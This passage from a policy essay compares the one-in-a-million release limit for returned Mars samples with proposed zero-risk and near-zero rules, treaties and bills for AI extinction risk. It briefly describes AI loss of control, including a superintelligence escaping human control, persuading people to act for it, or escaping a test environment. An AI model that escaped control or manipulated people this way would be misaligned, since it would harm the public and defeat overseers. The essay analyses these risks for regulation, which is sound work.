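Engels and colleagues also describe a "control half-life", the time it takes for the chance of having lost control to reach 50% if the same risk recurs at regular intervals. The half-life is almost six years if the risk is 1% each month, and about 58,000 years if it is one in a million each month.

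Tegmark hopes that several companies will calculate the constant and agree on it, which would create the "political will" for global safety rules. Agreement would be good evidence if the companies used different methods and tried to find fault with each other's work. If they all used the same games and scoring, they could agree on a number and all be wrong for the same reason. Companies that want to release a product have a motive to prefer a low number, so outside experts would need to repeat the calculations.

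## The near-zero standard for samples returned from other worlds

Rock brought back from Mars has a small, unknown chance of carrying living organisms, and those organisms would have a small, unknown chance of harming life on Earth. Space agencies' advisers decided that they could not measure either chance, so they set a limit above zero on the probability that Martian material escapes, which engineers can calculate.

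No mission has found life on Mars, and biologists can't tell whether Martian microbes would be dangerous. The European Science Foundation's *Mars Sample Return backward contamination* (2012) quotes the biologist Joshua Lederberg, who called the problem "a conceptual impasse". He reasoned that a Martian microbe would lack the subtle adaptations that parasites need to infect a host, but that our immune systems would be unprepared for anything so alien.

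### From a treaty to a number

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 obliges countries to avoid "adverse changes in the environment of the Earth" from extraterrestrial matter, without mentioning a probability. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, maintains guidelines on how to comply. For samples from places that might have life, COSPAR (2021) set an "absolute prohibition" on a destructive impact when the spacecraft returns. But nobody can build a capsule with exactly zero chance of crashing, so engineers need a maximum acceptable probability to decide when a design is good enough.

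The National Research Council's *Mars Sample Return* (1997) assessed whether a sample might contain life, what that life could do to the environment, and how a mission could prevent its release. The council, which advises the US government, thought significant harm unlikely but said the risk "is not zero."

Two years later, NASA's planetary protection officer drafted a requirement that the chance of releasing a single unsterilized particle 0.2 micrometers or more across be below one in a million. (A micrometer is a thousandth of a millimeter.) He set a size limit instead of requiring a gas-tight seal, which would have been much harder to build and monitor. The size came from the filters that laboratories used to remove microbes from air and liquids.

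In 2011, the European Space Agency (ESA) asked the European Science Foundation to review this rule. The foundation's 12 experts kept the probability but cut the particle size to a twentieth, because biologists had found smaller microbes and because viruses might matter too.

| Particle or limit | Diameter in micrometers |
|---|---|
| NASA's draft limit of 1999 | 0.2 |
| Narrowest known free-living microbes | About 0.12 |
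| Size above which the 2012 experts would accept no release | 0.05 |
| Smallest gene transfer agents (virus-like particles that carry genes between microbes) | 0.03 |
| Smallest known virus | 0.017 |
| Limit recommended in 2012 | 0.01 |

The experts would tolerate the release of a particle between 0.01 and 0.05 micrometers if engineers could do no better at a reasonable cost and independent reviewers agreed. They called the release of anything larger unacceptable "under any circumstance". Taken literally, this requires a zero chance of release. No container could meet that standard, because any container could break open in a crash and scatter grains of every size. The experts probably meant to rule out any design known to let such particles through.

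ESA's current standard, from 2019, adopts the 2012 recommendation almost word for word. Its text, given in Stoll (2026), *2025 ESF MSR study*, adds that the limit of one in a million covers the first 100 years after launch from Mars. The limit therefore applies to decades of storage and laboratory work as well as the flight. Each ESA project can adapt the standard to its own mission.

Other rules rely less on numbers. NASA's 2022 technical standard defines "robust containment" as the use of different, overlapping safeguards that can withstand stress and mistakes, without giving a probability. COSPAR (2026) calls protecting Earth the highest planetary protection priority in Mars exploration, but describes its policy as voluntary and not legally binding. NASA's procedural rules for robotic missions were due to expire on September 24, 2026 (NASA, 2026).

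### Release is not catastrophe

The European Science Foundation insisted that its limit was not an acceptable level of risk. A particle could escape and do nothing, because it would probably contain no life. Even a living microbe would have to survive on a warm, wet planet full of oxygen, reproduce, spread, and then either cause disease or displace other species. In simplified form:

P(global harm) = P(release) × P(life in the released material) × P(global harm if life is released)

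The table uses invented values for all three terms.

| Release | Life in the material | Global harm if life is released | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | Certain | Certain | One in a million |
| One in a million | One in 100 | One in 1,000 | One in 100 billion |
| One in 1,000 | One in 100 | One in 1,000 | One in 100 million |

The first row shows why a limit on release is useful even if nobody knows the other two terms. Neither can be higher than 1, so a mission that meets the limit has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing global harm through an accidental release. In the third row, the container fails 1,000 times as often as the rule allows, yet the total risk is lower than in the first row. An agency that trusted the invented values in the third row could save money on the container, but the experts did not want safety to depend on guesses about Martian biology.

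The experts had reason to be cautious, since nobody knows whether life exists on Mars, how likely a given sample is to contain it, or how it would interact with life on Earth. They thought scientists could share a belief that the risk is low, but could not measure it as a frequency.

Researchers can make better estimates for known diseases. One set of simulations for a high-security laboratory in Boston estimated a 4% chance of at least 1,000 infections among the public if a worker unknowingly caught the 1918 influenza virus. Such a model needs the incubation period, the death rate and the ways the disease spreads, and nobody knows these for a Martian organism. The organism could also hurt people without infecting them. Potato blight attacks plants, and its arrival in Ireland in 1845 led to about 1.5 million deaths from starvation.

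In 1990, NASA and ESA launched the Ulysses spacecraft, which carried radioactive plutonium, to study the sun. Its safety review shows how the calculation works when the later terms are known. Reviewers calculated that a release would raise the most exposed person's lifetime cancer risk by at most 1.5 in a million. The chance of such an accident was below one in 100,000, so the added risk was below 1.5 in 100 billion. The reviewers could calculate this because doctors know what plutonium does to the body.

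None of these figures is a probability of human extinction. That probability would be even lower, because an organism could ruin harvests across several continents and leave most people alive.

### Where one in a million came from

The figure comes more from custom than from calculation. It first appeared in a 1973 US government notice as a level of risk that was "essentially zero", and the Food and Drug Administration then used it for a person's lifetime risk, apparently without consulting many experts. Regulators elsewhere copied it, but some rules apply it to the chance of getting cancer over a lifetime and others to the chance of dying in a single year. The European Science Foundation said a justification for the number was "almost impossible" to find, but recommended keeping it because regulators treat it as a mark of excellence.

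NASA chose the figure in 1999 for two practical reasons. The public and governments already accepted it in other areas, and it was strict enough to show early what a safe mission would cost.

European aviation regulators could derive a limit from past accidents, which no one can do for Martian microbes. Records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, a tenth of them caused by failures in the aircraft's systems. The regulators decided that new aircraft should do no worse, which allowed one accident from system failures per ten million hours. They then arbitrarily assumed about 100 possible catastrophic failures and allowed each a chance of one in a billion per hour.

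Stoll reports that a review ESA commissioned in 2025 concluded that the limit was still adequate, but called it "a practical convention". The reviewers warned that recent pandemics may have changed how much risk people accept, and recommended asking the public. They also wanted the probabilities reassessed if a spacecraft found signs of life on Mars before the samples left.

The one-in-a-million limit on the chance of release can be strict enough even though it is a convention. If every release killed all eight billion people, a one-in-a-million chance would mean an average of 8,000 deaths. The society that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg imagined for the particle collider would accept an average of at most 1,000. It could still allow the mission if it put the chance that a release would kill everyone below one in eight, and most biologists would probably put that chance far lower.

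The limit also applies to one mission at a time, so the total risk would still grow with the number of missions.

### Containing the sample

Engineers plan to contain the Martian samples in stages. One design described by the European Science Foundation uses a small rocket to launch them into orbit around Mars, where a second spacecraft that has never touched the planet collects them. This is meant to "break the chain of contact", so that nothing exposed to Mars reaches Earth unless it is sealed in a container or sterilized. Mission managers need approval before launch from Earth, before the spacecraft leaves Mars, and before it commits to entering Earth's atmosphere.

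Sterilizing all the rock would be simpler, but it would kill any organisms scientists hope to study. Heat and radiation should destroy any carbon-based life, although unfamiliar chemistry would make it harder to confirm that they had. The usual test for sterility is to see whether anything grows, and even most microbes from natural environments on Earth don't grow in a laboratory.

Since engineers can't fly millions of test missions, they have to combine separate safeguards. If a seal fails once in 10,000 uses and sensors miss one failure in 100, the chance of an undetected leak is one in a million, which would already use up the whole allowance. The capsule could also break up in the atmosphere, carry dust on its outside or split open on landing, and material could escape later from a truck or laboratory. Sensors may reduce the risk by less than calculated, because they are often less reliable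 than the equipment they monitor.

On Earth, the samples would go to a laboratory built for the most dangerous pathogens, such as Ebola. SpaceNews reported that the National Research Council recommended this kind of facility in 2009, and recommended treating the samples as hazardous until tests showed otherwise. The European Science Foundation thought the most likely cause of a release was human error or a deliberate act in the laboratory, but ESA had not asked its experts to consider human factors.

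Scientists could also release dangerous material because tests wrongly indicated it was safe. In June 2026, *Mars Sample Return Campaign* (Cowing, 2026) publicized a protocol from a NASA and ESA team for deciding whether samples are safe. Suppose a sample has a 1% chance of containing a dangerous organism, and the tests miss one such organism in 1,000. The chance of releasing dangerous material this way would be one in 100,000, ten times the limit on accidental release, even if the container works perfectly.

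### Apollo's quarantine

NASA has already run one quarantine against possible life from another world, and it worked badly. Before the Moon landings, scientists could not rule out lunar microbes, so NASA built a laboratory in Houston and isolated the returning astronauts for three weeks. The historian Dagomar Degroot described the quarantine's failures in a 2023 article in the journal *Isis*.

When Apollo 11 splashed down in the Pacific in July 1969, the crew opened the hatch at sea. Any microbe in the cabin could have escaped before the quarantine in Houston began. Keeping the men sealed inside until a ship lifted the capsule aboard would have protected the ocean better but put them in more danger. In the laboratory, equipment leaked, and about two dozen workers exposed to lunar material had to go into quarantine. Degroot argues that officials gave more weight to the immediate safety of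 the astronauts than to a remote danger to everyone else. The quarantine seemed successful because the Moon turned out to have no life.

A written limit of one in a million would have done little to keep the Apollo hatch closed, because the astronauts needed air. If a plan meets that limit on paper but staff have a 1% chance of breaking a seal in an emergency, the real chance of release is about 10,000 times the limit. A robotic capsule avoids the Apollo problem because it carries no crew, but people will still handle the samples after landing.

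### The case for leaving the rocks on Mars

Some critics think no limit of this kind is good enough. A small campaign group, the International Committee Against Mars Sample Return, accepts that the danger is probably low, but opposes bringing samples to Earth before scientists have tested them elsewhere.

The European Science Foundation compared four versions of the precautionary principle. The strictest prohibits an activity unless its proponent shows that it poses "no appreciable risk of harm". Nobody could show this for Mars rock, so the rule would cancel the mission. The foundation's experts chose a milder version that requires the best available technology, and added the one-in-a-million limit so that engineers would have to develop something better if existing equipment could not meet it. The experts also warned that "specifying an unachievable goal" would not make a sample return safer.

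The experts are right that a mission can't have zero risk, but that isn't an argument against cancelling it. Leaving the rocks on Mars would eliminate the added risk, and giving up the knowledge they could provide is much easier to defend than giving up medicine or transport. The loss would still be considerable, because laboratories on Earth have far better instruments than a rover can carry, and different teams could repeat one another's experiments.

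Supporters of the mission can also point out that Martian rock already reaches Earth as meteorites. Scientists have studied more than 50, and large impacts may occasionally have carried live microbes between the planets. This suggests that Martian material isn't always disastrous. But a sealed sample would travel faster and in gentler conditions, so it might keep alive a fragile organism that would die in a meteorite.

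Another dispute is over how the agencies describe the danger. Science 2.0's *So many serious mistakes in NASA's environmental impact statement* attacks a draft in which NASA judged that environmental effects "would not be significant". As the blog quotes it, NASA reasoned that accidental re-entry was unlikely and that the samples were unlikely to do serious harm. The blog goes too far in claiming that this contradicts decades of studies, because those studies also call serious harm unlikely. But NASA's draft does sound more confident than the European experts, who wrote that nobody could show that the risk was low.

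### Who will bring samples back

In January 2026, the US Congress declined to fund the existing Mars Sample Return program, which left the rocks collected by NASA's Perseverance rover without a funded way to Earth. China plans to launch Tianwen-3 around 2028 and bring back at least 500 grams of Martian material around 2031, so that mission may be the first large test of these standards.

China helps set the international rules, since people from its space program sit on the panel that endorsed COSPAR's current policy. But no international inspector can stop a mission that fails to meet the one-in-a-million limit. NASA also has no legal mandate to make private companies follow its policy, according to IDA, an American research institute, although the Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for authorizing and supervising what companies do in space.

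A country that launches a spacecraft must pay for any damage the spacecraft causes on Earth, with no upper limit. The European Science Foundation doubted that this rule would cover a leak from a laboratory. It recommended a forum, open to every country, on the risks and benefits, because an accident could harm people whose governments had no part in the mission.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

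The two dangers share important features. A microbe that spreads through the oceans would be as hard to recall as a superintelligence that has escaped human control. In both cases, a few organizations would decide whether to take the risk, and everyone else would bear the consequences. There are also no past disasters of either kind from which to estimate the probability.

Planetary protection is therefore a useful precedent for people who want a very strict limit on AI. Agencies demanded containment without proof that Mars has dangerous life, and they didn't treat doubts about the probability as permission to go ahead. They also set the limit years before anyone had a sample to return, when changing the design was still cheap.

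The method itself is harder to copy. A container either holds a Martian particle of a given size or it doesn't, and the particle doesn't try to escape. An AI system could do great harm without leaving its developer's computers, by persuading people to act for it or giving them dangerous instructions. AI companies also let millions of people use their products, whereas the Mars rule is meant to keep untested material away from the public.

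Engineers can estimate the chance of a broken seal by testing seals. For AI, the nearest equivalent to release might be loss of control, and Tegmark's Compton constant is meant to measure the probability of that. But people could lose control gradually and disagree for years about whether it had happened, and no one can reliably calculate the probability in advance.

Biologists expect most Martian organisms to die on Earth even if they escape, so the limit on release probably leaves a large margin of safety. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, expect that an uncontrolled superintelligence would very likely cause human extinction. If they are right, a one-in-a-million limit on losing control would leave a risk of extinction close to one in a million.

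Delay is also a simpler choice for Mars samples than for AI. Leaving the rocks on Mars for another decade while engineers improve the container would not increase the risk of extinction.

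## Turning zero into a rule for AI developers

Space agencies gave their engineers a number to design to. A regulator who wanted no risk of extinction from AI would have to set the acceptable probability at zero and also write a rule that companies could follow and inspectors could check.

### What a regulator has to specify

The regulator has to make at least six decisions:

- **Outcome:** which event the rule should prevent.
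- **Unit:** whether the limit applies to each model, each company or each year.
- **Baseline:** what to compare the risk with.
- **Evidence:** what a developer has to show.
- **Judge:** who decides whether the evidence is good enough.
- **Default:** what happens while the judge is unsure.

Small differences in wording can change what a rule allows. In *Taking control*, a paper for Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Miotti (2025) recommends nuclear safety as a model for AI. He writes that a US reactor must have less than a 0.1% chance of increasing cancer risks for people who live nearby. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal is that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of fatal cancer that those people already face from other causes. A reactor that was certain to raise the risk very slightly would fail the test Miotti describes but meet the commission's goal.

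Lawmakers can base rules on outcomes that are easier to recognize than extinction and that an agency could still respond to afterward. Under a "kill switch" bill in the US House of Representatives, possible grounds for shutting down a model include at least 10 deaths, $100 million in damage, and a loss of control, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu.

Whoever judges the risk can have a conflict of interest. Miotti proposes an international consortium called MAGIC that would set the acceptable level of risk and be the only organization allowed to build the most powerful systems. It would therefore largely be judging its own work, although world leaders would also have to find the evidence convincing.

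Whether AI development continues or stops by default matters most when nobody can estimate the risk well. Miotti objects that AI companies' voluntary safety policies let development continue until tests reveal a dangerous capability. He would stop development until the company shows the risk is acceptable. US federal policy leans towards letting development continue, since a Trump administration executive order rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

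*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, is strict, but its default for medium-sized training runs is lenient. Governments must report these runs to an international agency in advance. If the agency neither replies nor asks for more time within 30 days, the run is approved.

### One model under four rules

Suppose a company has built a model, and independent evaluators' best estimate is that releasing it would add one in a million to the chance of human extinction. They are very unsure, and think there is a 5% chance the true figure is one in 1,000 or more. Whether the company may release the model depends on the form of the rule.

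| Form of rule | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero probability | Refused | The estimate is above zero |
| Proof of safety before development | Refused, probably before training starts | Nobody has an accepted way to prove safety |
| A limit of one in a million | Allowed on the best estimate, refused on the average | Which figure the regulator uses |
| Prohibition until a stated condition is met | Refused for now | The state of the whole field, not this model |

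A literal zero is the easiest rule to apply. The regulator would reject the company's application even if the estimated probability of extinction were one in a trillion. It would reject every other application too, so the rule would amount to a permanent ban.

American food law has a zero rule, the Delaney Clause of 1958, which bars any amount of a food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. The clause applies only after someone has found that a substance causes cancer, so it doesn't require a zero probability of cancer. Regulators can still approve other additives under the ordinary safety rules.

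An AI version of the clause would forbid any system found capable of causing extinction. The imaginary model might pass, because an uncertain estimate of one in a million is not a finding. Toxicologists can test an additive on rats, but no experiment could safely show that an AI system can cause extinction. The regulator would need a substitute test, such as whether a system can escape from a secure test environment.

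Proof of safety is harder to interpret. A mathematical proof is not currently possible, and if strong evidence is enough, the regulator still has to say what that evidence must establish. For example, evaluators might be 95% sure that a model's risk is below one in 1,000, but less sure that it is below one in 100,000.

The requirement is harder to meet before training, because a company asking for permission to train a model can offer only theory and results from earlier systems, whereas the evaluators studied a finished model. Miotti suggests that the company might have to show, for example, that it is aware of every fact the model has learned, or that breaking the model's safeguards would cost more than $100,000. None of this would yield a probability of extinction, and he concedes that experts don't yet know how to show that such systems are safe. Until they do, this rule blocks the same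 models as a literal zero would, but under this rule a better method could lead to approval.

A near-zero limit is less precise than it looks, because the model can pass or fail a limit of one in a million, depending on which estimate of its risk is used. The best estimate is exactly one in a million, which passes. But there is a 5% chance that the risk is one in 1,000, and that alone raises the average to at least one in 20,000, or 50 times the limit. A regulator who wanted 95% confidence would use the one-in-1,000 figure, which is 1,000 times the limit. The company would prefer the best estimate, so the law has to state which figure counts before anyone applies.

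Nuclear regulators include confidence in the standard. The International Atomic Energy Agency asks designers to ensure that accidents with large or early releases of radioactive material are "practically eliminated", meaning either that they are physically impossible or that experts can be highly confident they are extremely unlikely. European nuclear regulators add that designers can't show this solely by calculating a probability below some cut-off.

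"Practically eliminated" permits a tiny residual risk, although it sounds like zero. The imaginary model would fail, because the evaluators are far from highly confident in their estimate. A second model with the same best estimate but much better evidence might pass. Treating the two differently seems sensible, and it would let a regulator reject weak evidence without claiming that the risk is large.

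A prohibition that lasts until a condition is met applies to a system regardless of how likely that system is to cause extinction. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, for example, calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be safe. A prohibited system would have to wait for that consensus even if its own risk were one in a trillion. Once the prohibition ended, a company could release a far more dangerous system unless another rule applied, so the regulator needs to write that rule too.

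### Release conditions in proposed treaties and bills

Most real proposals combine these forms. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a halt led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares is president. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed in 2025, relies on audits by a network of national AI safety institutes.

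Two bills from 2026 go further than most treaty proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar describe the American bill in a summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The British bill began as ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*.

| Text | When development may go ahead | Nearest form of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti | When developers show that extinction risk is "below an acceptable level" | Proof of safety, against a limit that MAGIC would set |
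| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Under audit, unless the safety institutes judge the risk unacceptable | A limit without a number |
| Scher and colleagues | When conditions are "no longer catastrophically dangerous" | Prohibition with a release condition |
| Sanders and Casar, on advanced AI | When a new federal agency has set its rules | Prohibition with a release condition |
| Sanders and Casar, on superintelligence | Never | Permanent prohibition |
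| ControlAI, on superintelligence | Never | Permanent prohibition |

None of these rules requires anyone to show that the probability of extinction is zero. The permanent bans come closest in effect, but a court would only have to decide whether a system counts as superintelligence, not how likely it is to kill everyone.

Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Whether the imaginary model was allowed would therefore depend on the size of its training run, and nobody would ask about its risk if that run was below the lower limit.

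They leave the conditions for ending the halt open to debate. These could include several years of success in solving AI alignment problems, agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under worldwide monitoring. Governments might also want solutions to unemployment and concentrated power, so the halt could continue even after the risk of extinction had become very small.

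Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, but they don't give an acceptable probability for these conditions. They point out that other industries take strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. A regulator could use that comparison to set a limit. For example, a risk 300 times less likely than 10% is one in 3,000, and an accident with a million times fewer deaths than extinction would kill about 8,000 people. For AI to cause no more deaths on average than that accident, its chance of causing extinction would have to be below about one in three billion. This is only a rough guide, since we can't tell how much risk an industry would accept just from knowing that it takes precautions.

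The American bill's pause would instead end when administrative conditions were met. According to The Standard, it would cover systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations and last until the new department was fully staffed and had set the required safety rules. A government could meet both conditions quickly by hiring people and writing weak rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. The sponsors' summary calls for "safe and secure" development but doesn't specify a required level of safety.

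Sanders had set an even looser condition in March, in a U.S. Senate bill (2026) that would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress enacted legislation that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". Congress could meet that condition by passing a law, whether or not the law made extinction less likely.

ControlAI's draft comes closest to the refusal of trade-offs that zero tolerance implies. Anyone who intentionally works to develop superintelligence could be imprisoned for life, and having a good purpose would be no defence. The same penalties would apply to anyone who intentionally works on automating AI research. For other AI development, the draft sets a standard well short of certainty. Ministers would prescribe precautions and explain why these give "a reasonable degree of assurance".

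The draft also makes it an offence to act with reckless disregard for a "substantial risk" of developing superintelligence. Courts would presume a substantial risk if someone's work had materially improved an AI system's ability to hack computers, manipulate people, acquire money or develop weapons. The company with the imaginary model could trigger this presumption by making the model materially better at hacking, no matter how low the estimated risk of extinction was. Prosecutors would still have to show that a reasonable person in the company's position would have stopped or taken more care.

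Neither bill is law. The American one went to committees in a Republican-controlled Congress that was unlikely to pass it, and Sanders said he would revive it in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill in September 2026, as Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports. More than 70 lawmakers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it, but the government called it the wrong approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). Parliament scheduled a second reading for November 13. Bills of this type rarely become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes this one as unlikely to get much further.

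Some of the best-known existing rules let companies decide how much risk is acceptable. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could cause one. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, must assess the risk of losing control of a model, but they set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

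Company frameworks tend to set limits on what a model can do rather than on the probability of disaster. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI sorted dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical" levels and promised safeguards that would sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. That framework, the California law and the European code do not set a maximum acceptable probability of extinction, at zero or any other number.

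### The case for and against a bright line

A bright line is a rule that people either break or don't, like a ban on training above a fixed amount of computing power. A company and a regulator should be able to agree on how many operations a training run used, even if they can argue for years about whether a risk is one in a million or one in 100,000.

Supporters can argue that such a line is hard to weaken, and the Delaney Clause gives them some evidence. In the 1980s, the US Food and Drug Administration tried to allow dyes with negligible risks, including two with estimated lifetime cancer risks of at most one in nine million and one in 19 billion. In 1987, a federal appeals court ruled that the version of the clause for color additives made no exception for tiny risks. The agency was still applying that version in January 2025, when it withdrew approval for Red No. 3 in food because the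 dye caused cancer in male rats, though the agency said the process responsible does not occur in humans.

Congress was more flexible than the court. In 1977, it stopped the agency from banning the sweetener saccharin, and in 1996, it replaced the zero rule for pesticide residues with a standard of "reasonable certainty" of no harm. An absolute rule may therefore restrain companies and officials much better than it restrains the politicians who wrote it. Politicians would face far more pressure over advanced AI than they did over saccharin.

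A rule with no exceptions may also give up benefits for almost no added safety. The dye in the court's ruling carried a one-in-19-billion risk, so banning it protected almost nobody. Losing a dye hardly matters, but an equally strict rule for AI might block a system that could cure diseases, which could be a much greater loss.

Supporters can also say that a bright line avoids false precision, because nobody has to pretend to know the probability of extinction. This is an advantage, but a limit on computing power is also hard to set precisely. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations five years from now would produce a system that would take about 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup>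 operations today, far above their limit.

Their answer is to restrict research into better algorithms and let officials adjust the limit. In the treaty that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the agency's director could change the limit immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days without further approval. An adjustable limit suits a changing technology, but officials who can lower a limit can usually raise it too, which weakens its protection against erosion.

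Critics of a strict zero object that no inspector could verify that the risk is zero. A ban on certain activities largely avoids this problem. Scher and colleagues would require anyone with more than 16 leading AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to keep them in monitored facilities. Inspectors can count chips, but they might miss a secret data center, and even a perfect count wouldn't show that the risk was zero. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may one day have to compare the danger of a secret project with the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. The ban would not help with that choice, so leaders would have to weigh probabilities.

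Another objection is that a total ban gives everyone a reason to fight over definitions. Sanders and Casar's summary defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill as introduced, according to The Standard, covers only systems that surpass human abilities across most fields. An AI that equaled people at many tasks could therefore be illegal under the summary's definition but not the bill's. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. But a company could argue that its newest system falls just short of the definition.

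A ban can reduce this problem by not relying on the word "superintelligence" alone. Under the book's draft treaty, the agency would assume that anyone who trains a system above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so it would not have to prove what the system can do. ControlAI instead defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security by overcoming the army, the government, the intelligence services and the police. This is clearer than "smarter than humans", but nobody could safely test for it. ControlAI's draft therefore also restricts skills that might lead to superintelligence, and an expert would have to judge whether an improvement in hacking was "meaningful".
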